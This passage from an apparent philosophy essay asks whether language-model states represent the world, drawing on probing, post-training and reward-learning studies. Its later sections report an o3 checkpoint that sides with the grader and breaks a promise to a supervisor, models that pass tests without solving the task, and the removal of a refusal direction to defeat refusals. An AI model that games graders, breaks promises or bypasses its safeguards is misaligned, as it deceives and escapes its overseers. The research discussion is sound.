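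The truth therefore explains nearly all of the success, but the majority belief explains slightly more and can never explain less. The same is true of an image classifier whose labellers make systematic mistakes. Developers can give the truth a larger role by having raters look things up, or by discarding comparisons in which a later check finds the rater wrong. Facts then affect the training data even when they conflict with what the raters first believed, which strengthens the case for the fourth premise.

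A defender could also compare training to schooling. A pupil learns that Canberra is the capital of Australia from a teacher who ticks the answers she believes are right, yet the pupil's thought seems to be about Canberra and not about the teacher's opinion. This is good evidence that feedback from someone with beliefs doesn't automatically make those beliefs the content. However, the pupil has other sources and could find out that the teacher was wrong, for example by visiting the parliament. A pupil whose only contact with Australia was the ticks and other people's writing would be more like a network trained on text, but intuitions about what that pupil's thoughts are about are less firm.

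The ICML paper argues that a system can have some kinds of competence that concern the world, including understanding, without states directed at the world. So it does not take its conclusion to show that language models are incompetent.

### A borrowed connection to the world

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that training involves selection and that texts preserve traces of the world, but objects that philosophers developed teleosemantics for animals, whose survival depends on their own contact with the world. A frog that snaps at shadows, for example, goes hungry. A language model's training rewards adequate text, and the people who judge the text are the ones in contact with the world. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world comes from its raters.

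But a system's states can have content even when someone else sets its standard of success. A handler trains a sniffer dog by hiding explosives and giving the dog a toy when it finds them. Explosives don't matter to the dog's survival, and the handler alone decides what counts as success. Even so, training selects states in the dog that carry information about explosives. The dog can smell explosives, though, while a text-only model has no such contact with the things its text describes. Cojocariu's case therefore has to rest on this lack of contact, not on who sets the standard.

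Cojocariu does make that case, by distinguishing causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's cell is coupled to the fly, so it stops firing when the fly goes away. Fires are among the distant causes of a language model's weights, but its states don't change when a fire goes out. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. Life there soon changes how they use words such as "heavy" and "outside". Going outside can now kill them, but the model might still suggest stepping outside for fresh air, and would go on doing so until its developers trained it on texts from Mars.

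This example shows that the model's states don't track Mars, but they could still be about Earth. When builders demolish a school, someone's memory of it doesn't change and is still a memory of that school. The frog's cell is a poor standard for all representation because it is part of perception, where a state has to keep up with what is happening now. Coelho Mollo and Millière's first condition allows information to arrive indirectly, and their second concerns the past.

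This dispute stems from a disagreement about what needs explaining. For Cojocariu, grounding is an organism's lived encounter with the world, which exists before language and which language can't transmit. Teleosemantics describes this encounter in a frog but doesn't explain it, and no test of a model's answers or internal states could show that the model has had one. If grounding is this kind of encounter, a model can't gain it by meeting Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions. But researchers who say that an activation represents a board position usually aren't claiming that the model has encountered a board.

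### The argument from pre-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough to select for content about the world. There are far more ways of describing a situation than there are situations, so a model can save much space by representing the situation separately from the wording. For example, if there are 195 countries and 500 ways of saying what a country's capital is, a model that memorised every sentence would need 97,500 entries, while one that stored the capitals and the phrasings separately would need 695. Limited space therefore favours states that track the situations the text describes.

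They think this is most plausible in domains with strict rules, such as Othello. Ordinary text has few such rules. The 195 entries might be countries' capitals or the names that writers usually give as capitals, and the saving is the same either way. Grindrod likewise finds it hard to identify a function in pre-training that involves the world, because the task is to predict missing words.

Differences between writers can favour a model that represents more than a typical writer's opinion. Suppose a model has to predict ten writers, each of whom makes five mistakes about capitals that the others don't make. Ten complete lists of 195 capitals would take 1,950 entries, but one shared list and fifty exceptions would take 245. The shared list that needs the fewest exceptions is the true one, because the facts are what the writers' beliefs have in common. If all ten make the same mistake, the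 shared list will contain it. Pre-training, like training on raters' choices, can therefore favour information about facts over any one person's errors, but not over an error that everyone makes.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider whether selection could happen during a single run. A pre-trained model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, such as matching the word "cyan" with the right numbers for its red, green and blue. Some researchers think the model does this by performing a kind of optimisation as it processes the prompt. If so, it might select activations for getting colours right, even though its original training concerned only text. But this selection would last no longer than the prompt and would leave the weights unchanged. It is doubtful that such a short history can give a state a function, at least on theories that explain a thing's function by why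 it persists.

### Images and bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's internal states can be about the world without a camera or a robot body, since text-only models can meet their two conditions. They also argue that adding either would not be enough, since content depends on which states training selects and why.

One of their examples is CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with their captions. Its training rewards only correct matches, so they doubt that its states have the function of carrying information about the things in the pictures. This doubt is hard to reconcile with their argument from pre-training. If the Othello board explains why some moves follow others, then horses explain why certain pictures go with certain captions, since each pair exists because someone photographed a horse and described it. If Othello-GPT can acquire states about the world in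 this way, it is unclear why CLIP can't.

The robot example is more convincing. SayCan combines a language model with a robot that can fetch and carry. When someone says they have spilled a drink, the language model breaks the job into steps, such as finding a sponge, and other software moves the robot. But nobody trains the language model further on whether the robot succeeds. Its states have the same history as they had before it was connected to the robot, so on this account they have the same content.

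The result is different when training depends on what the robot does. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent vision-language-action models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on a combination of images, instructions, and the robot's body position and movements. Training preserves some of these models' states because they help the robot change its surroundings as intended. Such systems also avoid much of Harnad's objection, since they learn to recognise and handle at least some of the things their words refer to.

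### Rewards that need no rater

Post-training increasingly uses rewards that a program can check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the loss as

$$L_{\text{RLVR}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(q,y^*)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\left[\text{verify}(y,y^*)\right]+\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right]$$

The model produces an answer $y$ to a question $q$, and a checker compares it with a reference $y^*$, such as a stored solution or a set of tests. The result is often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. The last term keeps the model close to its earlier version.

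This is also a clearer case of selection than pre-training, because real variants compete and the outcome depends on whether they work. In group relative policy optimisation, a common version of the method, the model produces several answers to the same question, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. If a program scores 1 for passing its tests and 0 for failing, and two out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

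Checkers differ in how much they still depend on people's beliefs:

| Training signal | What each update depends on | How the signal can reward a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | What a writer wrote | Writers repeat a misconception |
| Preference between answers | What a rater chose | Raters share the misconception |
| Database lookup | A stored answer | Someone entered a wrong answer |
| Program tests | What the program does when it runs | The tests are wrong or too few |
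| Proof checker | Whether each step follows from the rules | Someone mistranslated the problem into formal language |

Checking answers against a database is much like using raters, because the standard is still somebody's belief, written down in advance. When the check is to run a program, people still write the tests and decide what output to expect, but their beliefs don't determine what the program does. If it crashes, it fails, even if every engineer expected it to work. Matching the engineers' expectations therefore helps a model only if the program behaves as they expect, whereas with raters, matching the facts helped only because the raters believed them. By Shea's standard, this favours content about what programs do over content about what people think they do.

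It also answers part of an objection in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), which holds that people can test a sentence against the world, while a language model never gets outside language. If a model claims that its program sorts a list, the checker can test the claim by running the program. The checker is outside the model, so this doesn't show that the model can itself compare its claims with the world. But training preserves or weakens the model's states because of the result of that comparison, which is all the fourth premise requires.

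Informational accounts have the same trouble with mathematics as with Santa Claus. A theorem can't fail to be true, so no state can reduce uncertainty about it. But attempted proofs can be valid or invalid, and a proof checker rejects the invalid ones even when people find them persuasive. Training with a checker could therefore select for states that carry information about whether a step is valid. Those states would be about something other than human beliefs, though it is odd to call validity part of the world.

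These points don't extend to Paris or Peano. Tests and proof checkers select for information about programs and proofs, so they can't show that a state about a city has world-directed content. For most topics, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* predicts that checkable rewards will supplement human judgement rather than replace it. Training would have the same advantage for ordinary objects only if it depended on what happens to those objects, as it does for some robots.

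Even with programs, the content may not be what researchers expect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that a model can pass a test by exploiting its weaknesses, without solving the problem. If the tests for a sorting program use the same three lists every time, a program that returns three stored answers will pass. Training might then preserve a state that tracks "code that passes these tests", which covers most working programs and some that don't work. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that models' contents are partly alien in this way and don't match human concepts. Such a state would still have content about the world, since whether a program passes depends on what a computer does when it runs the program. But a researcher who found the state with a probe for correct code would probably mislabel it as tracking correctness.

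## When later training or use changes what a state does

A typical chatbot goes through several stages of training, and people may then use it for something that none of those stages rewarded. If a state's content depends on what training selected the state to do, or on what it does now, a later stage could change that content even if it barely changes the state.

### Before and after post-training

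Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama-3.1-8B in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. The base model was trained only to predict text, the fine-tuned version was also trained to imitate example answers, and the "instruct" version went through all of post-training.

They first looked for the places where each version uses stored facts. As Marks and Tegmark had done with Toronto and Chicago, they moved activations one at a time from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one. They then measured how strongly the model leaned towards calling the false statement true:

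$$M=\log\frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

This swap mattered at almost the same token positions and layers before and after post-training. Across seven datasets, the maps of its effect in the base and instruct models correlated at 0.98 or higher. The maps are coarse because Du and colleagues set all values in the lower half of the range to zero. At single positions, the two models still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

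Du and colleagues also moved activations between the base model and its post-trained versions. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained versions, but transfers in the other direction often failed. Post-training seems to have kept the old representations of facts and added new ones.

Du and colleagues used Marks and Tegmark's method to find the truth direction in base and post-trained models, and the two directions were highly similar. A probe trained on the base model classified the instruct model's activations for statements about cities with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for a probe trained on the instruct model. Across six datasets, the two probes' accuracies never differed by more than 3.8 points. The base model's direction also flipped the instruct model's answers between TRUE and FALSE about as well as the instruct model's own direction did.

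Refusal was different. Du and colleagues found a refusal direction in each version by comparing activations for harmful and harmless requests. They then removed one of these directions from the instruct model while it read harmful requests, or added one while it read harmless requests. The table shows how often the instruct model refused.

| Direction removed or added | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
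|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| The instruct model's own | 1% | 100% |
| The fine-tuned version's | 36% | 98% |
| The base model's | 95% | 8% |

When Du and colleagues added the base model's direction to the earlier, fine-tuned version, the model refused 85% of harmless requests. A researcher who labelled this direction "refusal" in the base model could therefore still use the label for some purposes after the first stage of post-training, but hardly at all after the last.

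The datasets contain only simple, unambiguous statements, for which truth, common belief and what raters approve of nearly always coincide. The direction could have changed from representing one of these to representing another without affecting the results, so carrying the label "truth" from one version of the model to another is less safe than it looks.

Post-training can also leave a state in place but change how much it influences the model's output. Du and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues of a model trained with direct preference optimisation to produce less toxic text. The vectors that promote toxic words were still in the model, but it had learned to bypass them. A functional-role account implies that these vectors may have lost some of their content along with their influence. Their history still gives them the function of predicting toxic text.

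### Changes within one conversation

A direction can behave differently even when nobody changes the weights. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through empty space, and recorded its activations over both possible answers. They trained a linear classifier to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. If $\phi(q,a)$ is the classifier's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, their measure is

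$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\left[\phi(q_i,a_i^+)-\phi(q_i,a_i^-)\right]$$

where $a_i^+$ is the factual answer and $a_i^-$ the other one. A negative margin means that, on balance, the false answers lie further towards the "factual" side.

In a warm-up experiment, a user told the model to give the opposite of each real answer because it was opposite day. After two examples, the margin for new science questions was negative. The model's behaviour had also flipped, with its accuracy on general facts falling from 99.0% to 11.8%. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this direction may always have represented whichever answer the model treats as the right one to give, rather than factuality. That is usually the factual answer, because post-training rewards factual answers.

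They therefore trained a new classifier on ordinary and opposite-day prompts together, so it had to find the facts under either rule. Then they replayed two conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin for general science questions stayed positive throughout, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The same happened when Gemma wrote its own side of the conversation about consciousness.

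I think these two flips have different explanations. On opposite day, answers to unrelated science questions switched sides, as expected if the original direction represents "the answer to give". In the chakra conversation, the new direction still separated true from false answers to general questions, and only answers about the topic switched sides. If the direction's meaning had reversed, answers to the general questions would have switched too. So either the direction represents truth and the model misrepresents a few claims, or it represents something like "true according to the character I am playing" and the model makes no mistake.

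Two further results favour the view that the state is about the character the model is playing. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung with the side the model was playing. It moved much less after the model wrote science-fiction stories, which gave it no part to play. This evidence comes from a small number of conversations, and the effect depends on model size, since a 4-billion-parameter Gemma hardly showed it.

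Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along a direction could push the model's answers one way early in a conversation and the opposite way later. An etiological account has to give the direction the same content throughout, because its training history doesn't change during the conversation, whereas a functional-role account can let the content change with the direction's effects. But Lampinen and colleagues steered activations before the answer and trained their classifiers on activations from the answer itself, so the steering and classifier experiments may not concern the same states.

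### Siding with the grader

Reinforcement learning can also change which information a model acts on. During this training, an automated grader scores the model's answers. A model that acts on what the grader will reward and a model that acts on what its developers intend will behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so we can't distinguish them by their answers in training.

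Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, a run aimed at capabilities that included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents according to which the grader rewards, for example, double quotation marks in code, while users prefer single ones. They fine-tuned another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. If $R$ is how often the model then uses double quotation marks, the measure is

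$$\Delta=\text{logit}\,R(\text{grader: double; users: single})-\text{logit}\,R(\text{grader: single; users: double})$$

where $\text{logit}\,R=\log\frac{R}{1-R}$. A positive $\Delta$ means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents set the grader's preference against someone else's because simpler documents, which described only one party's preference, had given misleading results. Models inferred that other parties probably shared that preference, so a model that changed its style might have been trying to please its users rather than the grader.

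Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to any preference they had read about. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

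The largest effects were on honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change of belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one.

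Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four evaluations. The change in the gap from early to late checkpoints is therefore better evidence than its size at any one checkpoint.

The early and late checkpoints had been given the same documents. Højmark and colleagues considered whether the later ones had just learned them better, and concluded that this and several other explanations did not adequately account for the results. Whatever internal state carries the model's belief about the grader seems to have gained more influence on its behaviour during training. The researchers measured that behaviour and didn't look for the state itself.

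### One false belief, three kinds of training

Suppose three language models each have a direction that usually separates true statements from false ones. In each of them, the statement "You can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon" lands firmly on the "true" side. The models differ in how they were trained:

- One has only predicted text, most of it by people who believe the claim.
- One has also trained on the preferences of judges who look up the facts, though they never happened to check this claim.
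- One has also trained on the preferences of raters who believe the claim.

The claim is false, but it doesn't follow that the activation is an error. The theories of content disagree about that:

| Account | Text prediction only | Fact-checked preferences | Raters who share the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking, by information alone | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Tracking, by selection | Probably correct | Error | Disputed |
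| Functional role | Error if the model reasons from the claim as a fact | Error if the model reasons from the claim as a fact | Error if the model reasons from the claim as a fact |
| Human language | The sentence is false, but this doesn't settle what the state is about | The sentence is false, but this doesn't settle what the state is about | The sentence is false, but this doesn't settle what the state is about |

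If a state represents whatever it carries the most information about, some content that includes the misconception will always fit the state's behaviour at least as well as truth does. For the same reason, the horse unit did not count as being in error.

In teleosemantics, what a state represents depends on its training history. During the first model's training, the direction helped to predict what people write, and it did so again in this case. Training on text prediction may favour facts over one writer's errors, but hardly over a mistake that most of the writers share. In the fact-checked model, the activation is an error whether the direction represents truth or what the judges would accept, because the claim is false and the judges would have rejected it.

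Teleosemanticists disagree about the model with mistaken raters. On the view defended in *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, the model's direction is about human beliefs, so the activation is correct. If the developers had told the raters to judge accuracy, Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument from post-training would favour calling the activation an error, even though the raters would never have corrected it.

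On a functional-role account, researchers should look at what the model does with the claim. For example, they could ask the model whether an astronaut on the Moon could photograph the Wall. If the activation leads the model to answer yes, the model is treating the claim as a fact. If the model answers no, but the activation makes it predict the claim in a schoolchild's essay, the direction more plausibly represents what people commonly believe, and does so accurately.

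Højmark and colleagues' experiment with invented documents is a real case of this kind. A checkpoint learned from the documents, purely by predicting text, that the grader rewards single quotation marks. The state it acquired is accurate as a record of the documents but false as a belief about OpenAI's actual grader. Millikan's theory gives a reason to call it false, because it holds that a state's content depends on the part of the system that uses the state. If reinforcement learning built the part that adjusts the model's code to suit the grader, that part succeeded in the past when the states it relied on matched what the grader rewarded. The same standard would apply to the new state, even though text prediction produced it.

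### Which moment fixes content

Suppose that the three models in the table have the same weights. They will respond identically to every prompt and intervention, so their directions have the same functional role. On teleosemantics, though, the activation for the Great Wall could be an error in one model and correct in another.

This is the problem of Swampman, Davidson's accidental copy of a human being. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss two versions of it for language models. In Swamp LLM, a model's random starting weights happen to equal those of a fully trained model. They deny that this model's states are about anything, because no causal chain connects the states to the world and nothing selected them. Without selection, nothing makes some of the model's outputs successes and others failures.

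In their other case, Lucky Pre-Training, a model happens to reach a post-trained model's weights by text prediction alone, so it lacks whatever content post-training would have added. In the Great Wall example, an activation could therefore be mistaken in the fact-checked model but correct in a model that reached the same weights by text prediction alone.

The essay *Teleosemantics & Swampman* treats this as a choice between two meanings of "optimised". In the historical sense, something is optimised only if a process actually optimised it. In the structural sense, it is enough that we can predict many of its features by assuming it is good at some task. The structural sense gives Swampman's thoughts content, but it also implies that gas particles drifting through space would mean something if they happened to form "1+1=2". James Diacoumis, a commenter on the essay, tries to exclude the gas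 but not Swampman by requiring one mechanism that produces a state and another that uses it.

The essay also reports Papineau's defence of the historical idea. He argues that teleosemantics is a theory about the actual world, like the theory that water is H₂O, so an imaginary exception doesn't refute it. This is a reasonable reply to Swampman, but it works less well for language models, because engineers can make new weights without the usual training, for example by averaging the weights of two trained models. The two original models have training histories, but no training step ever tested the averaged weights as a whole.

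Someone who accepts the historical idea can still say that Swampman soon acquires thoughts about things, because his brain starts to correct its expectations as he looks around. Swamp LLM can't do this if its weights stay frozen, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think that even brief fine-tuning would begin to give its states functions.

If a little training is enough to give a state a function, a little more might replace that function. Penguins' wings evolved from wings that were for flying, but they are now for swimming. If recent selection determines a state's function in the same way, post-training could give the truth direction a new content without changing the direction itself, provided that post-training now maintains it. Du and colleagues' results don't show whether post-training maintained the direction or just left it alone. Researchers could test this by damaging the direction slightly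 and then resuming post-training. If training repairs the damage because doing so improves the answers, there is a good case that post-training helps determine the direction's function.

### Functions from deployment

Tools usually get their purposes from people. Williams, the philosopher who asked whether language models exploit structural correspondences, applied this idea to AI in a talk at ESPP (2026), a conference on philosophy and psychology. The paper, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, replaces training history with what it calls deployment functions. They come at two levels:

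1. An AI system has the deployment function of doing $G$ if people design, deploy or use it to do $G$.
2. A component has the deployment function of doing $F$ if it contributes to the system's doing $G$ by doing $F$.

A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions is therefore for answering factual questions, even if it trained only on predicting text.

One objection, which Williams attributes to Hurshman, is that engineers can't intend anything for the parts of a neural network when they don't know what those parts do. Williams answers with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so Williams holds that forming the plates was the minerals' function. A direction in a network could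 likewise have a function because it contributes to something people want from the whole system, even if nobody knows the direction exists.

On this view, the Great Wall activation is clearly an error if people use the model to answer factual questions, whichever of the three kinds of training the model had. The view also helps to decide whether the state's content is truth or common belief. Matching either one usually leads to right answers, but only a closer match with the facts would improve them. Models with the same weights and the same use have states with the same content, and even Swamp LLM's states could acquire functions as soon as someone started using it.

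Williams says a theory of functions for AI must set a standard that a component can fail to meet, allow for misrepresentation, and suit what interpretability researchers want to explain. Williams thinks etiological functions meet only the first two requirements, because researchers mostly want to predict and fix failures that arise when people use a model today. Cummins functions, which depend only on what a part contributes to some capacity, don't set a standard that the part can fail to meet.

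Taken literally, the definition of a component's function seems to rule out failure, because a component that fails to do $F$ contributes nothing by doing $F$ and so doesn't have $F$ as its function. Williams's phrase "characteristic contribution" suggests defining function by what the component usually contributes. The truth direction could then have the function of tracking truth because it usually helps in that way, and the Great Wall case would be one of its failures. But a component that had never worked would have no function under this definition, whereas a heart that has been defective since birth still has the function of pumping blood.

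### Two purposes at once

Williams's definition counts every purpose people have for a system, and those purposes can conflict. Suppose a company uses a model to answer schoolchildren's questions, and a polling firm uses it to predict the public's answers. When the activation for the Great Wall lands on the "true" side, it misleads the children but helps the pollsters. On this definition, the activation seems to be an error for the company and correct for the polling firm, even if both requests run on the same machine at the same time.

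The same thing can serve one function well and another badly without contradiction, as a kitchen knife can be a good knife and a bad screwdriver. Similarly, one could say that the direction represents truth relative to one use of the model and common belief relative to another. But then "this direction represents truth" would no longer be a complete claim about a model. A developer who sold a probe for the direction as a lie detector would have to say which use of the model the probe was for.

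Conflicting purposes can give a state the same content. Someone who uses a model to write convincing lies wants the opposite of what the school wants, but the model has to track what is true in order to avoid stating it. The truth direction would serve both purposes by tracking truth.

Purposes can also change in the middle of a conversation. Moving claims about chakras to the "true" side may be what a user needs when they want the chatbot to play a guru, but it is an error when they sincerely want to know whether chakras exist. Nothing inside the model has to differ between the two cases, so an account based on deployment can't explain why the direction flipped, though it can identify the users for whom the flip was a failure.

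### An aim no user has

Deployment functions work less well for the tendency that Højmark and colleagues measured. They cite Anthropic's findings about another model, Claude Fable 5, whose internal states differ between training environments that are easier to cheat in and those that are harder. That difference grew during training, as did the model's unspoken reasoning about graders. When Anthropic steered the model against its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and received less reward in training.

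People who use Claude to write software don't want it to please a grader. A state that tracks the grader's tests might still have a deployment function when those tests check what users want, because tracking them would then help the model write working code. But if a state leads a model to break a promise because the model predicts that a grader will reward the result, the state contributes to nothing that users or developers want. On Williams's definition, it then has no deployment function, and so it would seem to have no content.

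Williams could reply that developers do use a model to score well while they are training it. But they want high scores only as a sign of good work, and the problem arises when high scores no longer indicate good work. Another reply is that the state is a defect, like a crack in concrete, which engineers can study without asking what it is for. This is enough to say that something has gone wrong, but not to predict when the model will next break a promise, because that depends on what information about the grader the state passes to the rest of the network.

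Williams argues for deployment functions partly on the grounds that they help predict such failures, but here training history is more useful for predicting them. If training preserved the state because keeping track of the grader earned reward, then keeping track of the grader is the state's function, whether or not anyone intended it. A functional-role account also assigns the state content, based on what the state makes the model do. Both accounts fit the late o3 checkpoint, which kept or broke its promise largely depending on what it had learned about the grader and OpenAI's leadership.

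## What probes and interventions can establish about content

Højmark and colleagues inferred a change inside o3 from a change in its behaviour. To find out what a particular internal state represents, researchers also need evidence about the state itself. Their usual methods each test something different:

| Method | What it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Whether activations carry information about a property | Whether the model uses the information |
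| Control task | Whether the probe found the information or learned the answers itself | Whether the model uses the information |
| Intervention | Whether changing a state changes the output | Which of several related properties the state is about |
| Study of training | Why training produced and kept the state | Whether the state still does the same thing |

### Harding's three criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns three widely accepted conditions on representation into experiments. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if:

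1. it carries information about the property;
2. the system uses that information to perform its task;
3. an individual activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding treats these criteria as building blocks rather than a new theory of content, so supporters of Millikan, Neander and Harman could all adapt the tests.

Probes test the first criterion. If $Z$ is the property and $h$ the activation, their mutual information can be written as

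$$I(Z;h)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property and $H(Z\mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's average loss can't be lower than this remaining uncertainty, so the loss on new examples sets an upper limit on it. For example, if half the statements in a test are true, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about truth. A probe with a high loss doesn't show that the information is missing, because a different probe might find it.

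To test the second criterion, a researcher removes the information and sees whether the output gets worse. This is difficult because nobody knows how the later layers read the information. Harding therefore trains several plausible probes as stand-ins for those layers. An intervention counts as removing the information only if it makes all of these probes less certain and leaves the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged.

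The output must then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model reads "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If an activation represents the subject as singular, removing that information should move both probabilities towards 50%. If the model instead switched to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its predictions might also be worse, but the intervention would have disturbed something other than number.

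Harding illustrates the third criterion with BERT and the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". Suppose BERT wrongly classifies the sentence as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has treated "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes an activation so that probes classify the word as a noun, without changing the outputs of probes for other properties. If BERT then rates the sentence as more grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word.

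In this test, the task determines what counts as an error, and Harding lets the researcher choose the task. The result for the Great Wall activation therefore depends on that choice, since correcting the activation would improve answers to factual questions but worsen predictions of text by people who believe the claim. A theory of content has to specify which task matters.

### Whether the probe learned the answers itself

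A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may succeed by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to sort words into 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that every "cat" might count as an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity:

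| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate, but the neural network probe can memorise nearly all the random labels, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

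To test a truth probe, researchers could randomly assign each city the label "true" or "false" and use that label for every statement about the city. If a probe predicted these labels well, its success with real labels might depend partly on which cities happened to appear in true statements.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but criticises the design of this control task. The word "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but the control task gives it the same label everywhere. The best way to do the task is therefore just to memorise each word's label, which makes it quite unlike a real linguistic task.

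Researchers can design controls to rule out a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

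Controls of this kind cannot show that a model uses the information a probe detects. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models encode some linguistic properties incidentally, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a probe may pick up information left over from earlier processing.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small neural networks to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. They tested each probe on a topic missing from its training data, such as animals or inventions, with fairly impressive results. Levinstein and Herrmann (*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, 2023) rebuilt the method on LLaMA-30B and got accuracies from 69% to 97%, depending on the topic and layer.

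They then negated the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the range of accuracies across three layers. About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Topic | Original statements | Negated, after training on other topics | Negated, after training on the originals and another topic's negations |
|---|---|---|---|
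| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Even probes trained on the original facts and on 550 negated statements about companies did little better than chance on the negated facts. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlated with truth in the training statements.

Scores below 50% need explaining too, since a probe that had learned nothing useful would score about 50%. Nor did the probes simply ignore "not", because they would then have scored about 18% on the negated facts. *Truth is universal*, by Bürger and colleagues, suggests an answer. They found two relevant directions, a general one $\mathbf{t}_G$ and one, $\mathbf{t}_P$, that reverses when a statement contains a negation. True and false statements then differ along $\mathbf{t}_G+\mathbf{t}_P$ if they are affirmative and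 along $\mathbf{t}_G-\mathbf{t}_P$ if they are negated. A linear probe that looks along the first of these will separate negated statements in proportion to

$$(\mathbf{t}_G+\mathbf{t}_P)^{\top}(\mathbf{t}_G-\mathbf{t}_P)=|\mathbf{t}_G|^2-|\mathbf{t}_P|^2$$

If $\mathbf{t}_P$ is the longer vector, the result is negative, and the probe gives false negated statements higher scores than true ones. The same arithmetic would explain why Vicidomini's axis for affirmative sentences ranked negated ones in the wrong order. It applies only loosely to Levinstein and Herrmann's probes, because they were not linear.

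Bürger and colleagues' classifier distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy. The earlier probes therefore failed on negation because of flaws in the probes and their training data, so their failure is poor evidence that language models lack a representation of truth.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on logically transformed statements and on question answering, although not every model had a consistent truth direction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticised the assumptions of earlier probes and built one with a third option, "neither". A probe with only two options has to classify every statement as true or false, even if the model has no information about it. In 2026, Vicidomini's combined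 direction handled negation well, but in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment the probe's classification of the claims about chakras reversed.

These tests vary the grammar, topic and conversation. They can rule out rival interpretations such as "true if the sentence has no negation", but they can hardly rule out "commonly believed".

### Standards for belief-like states

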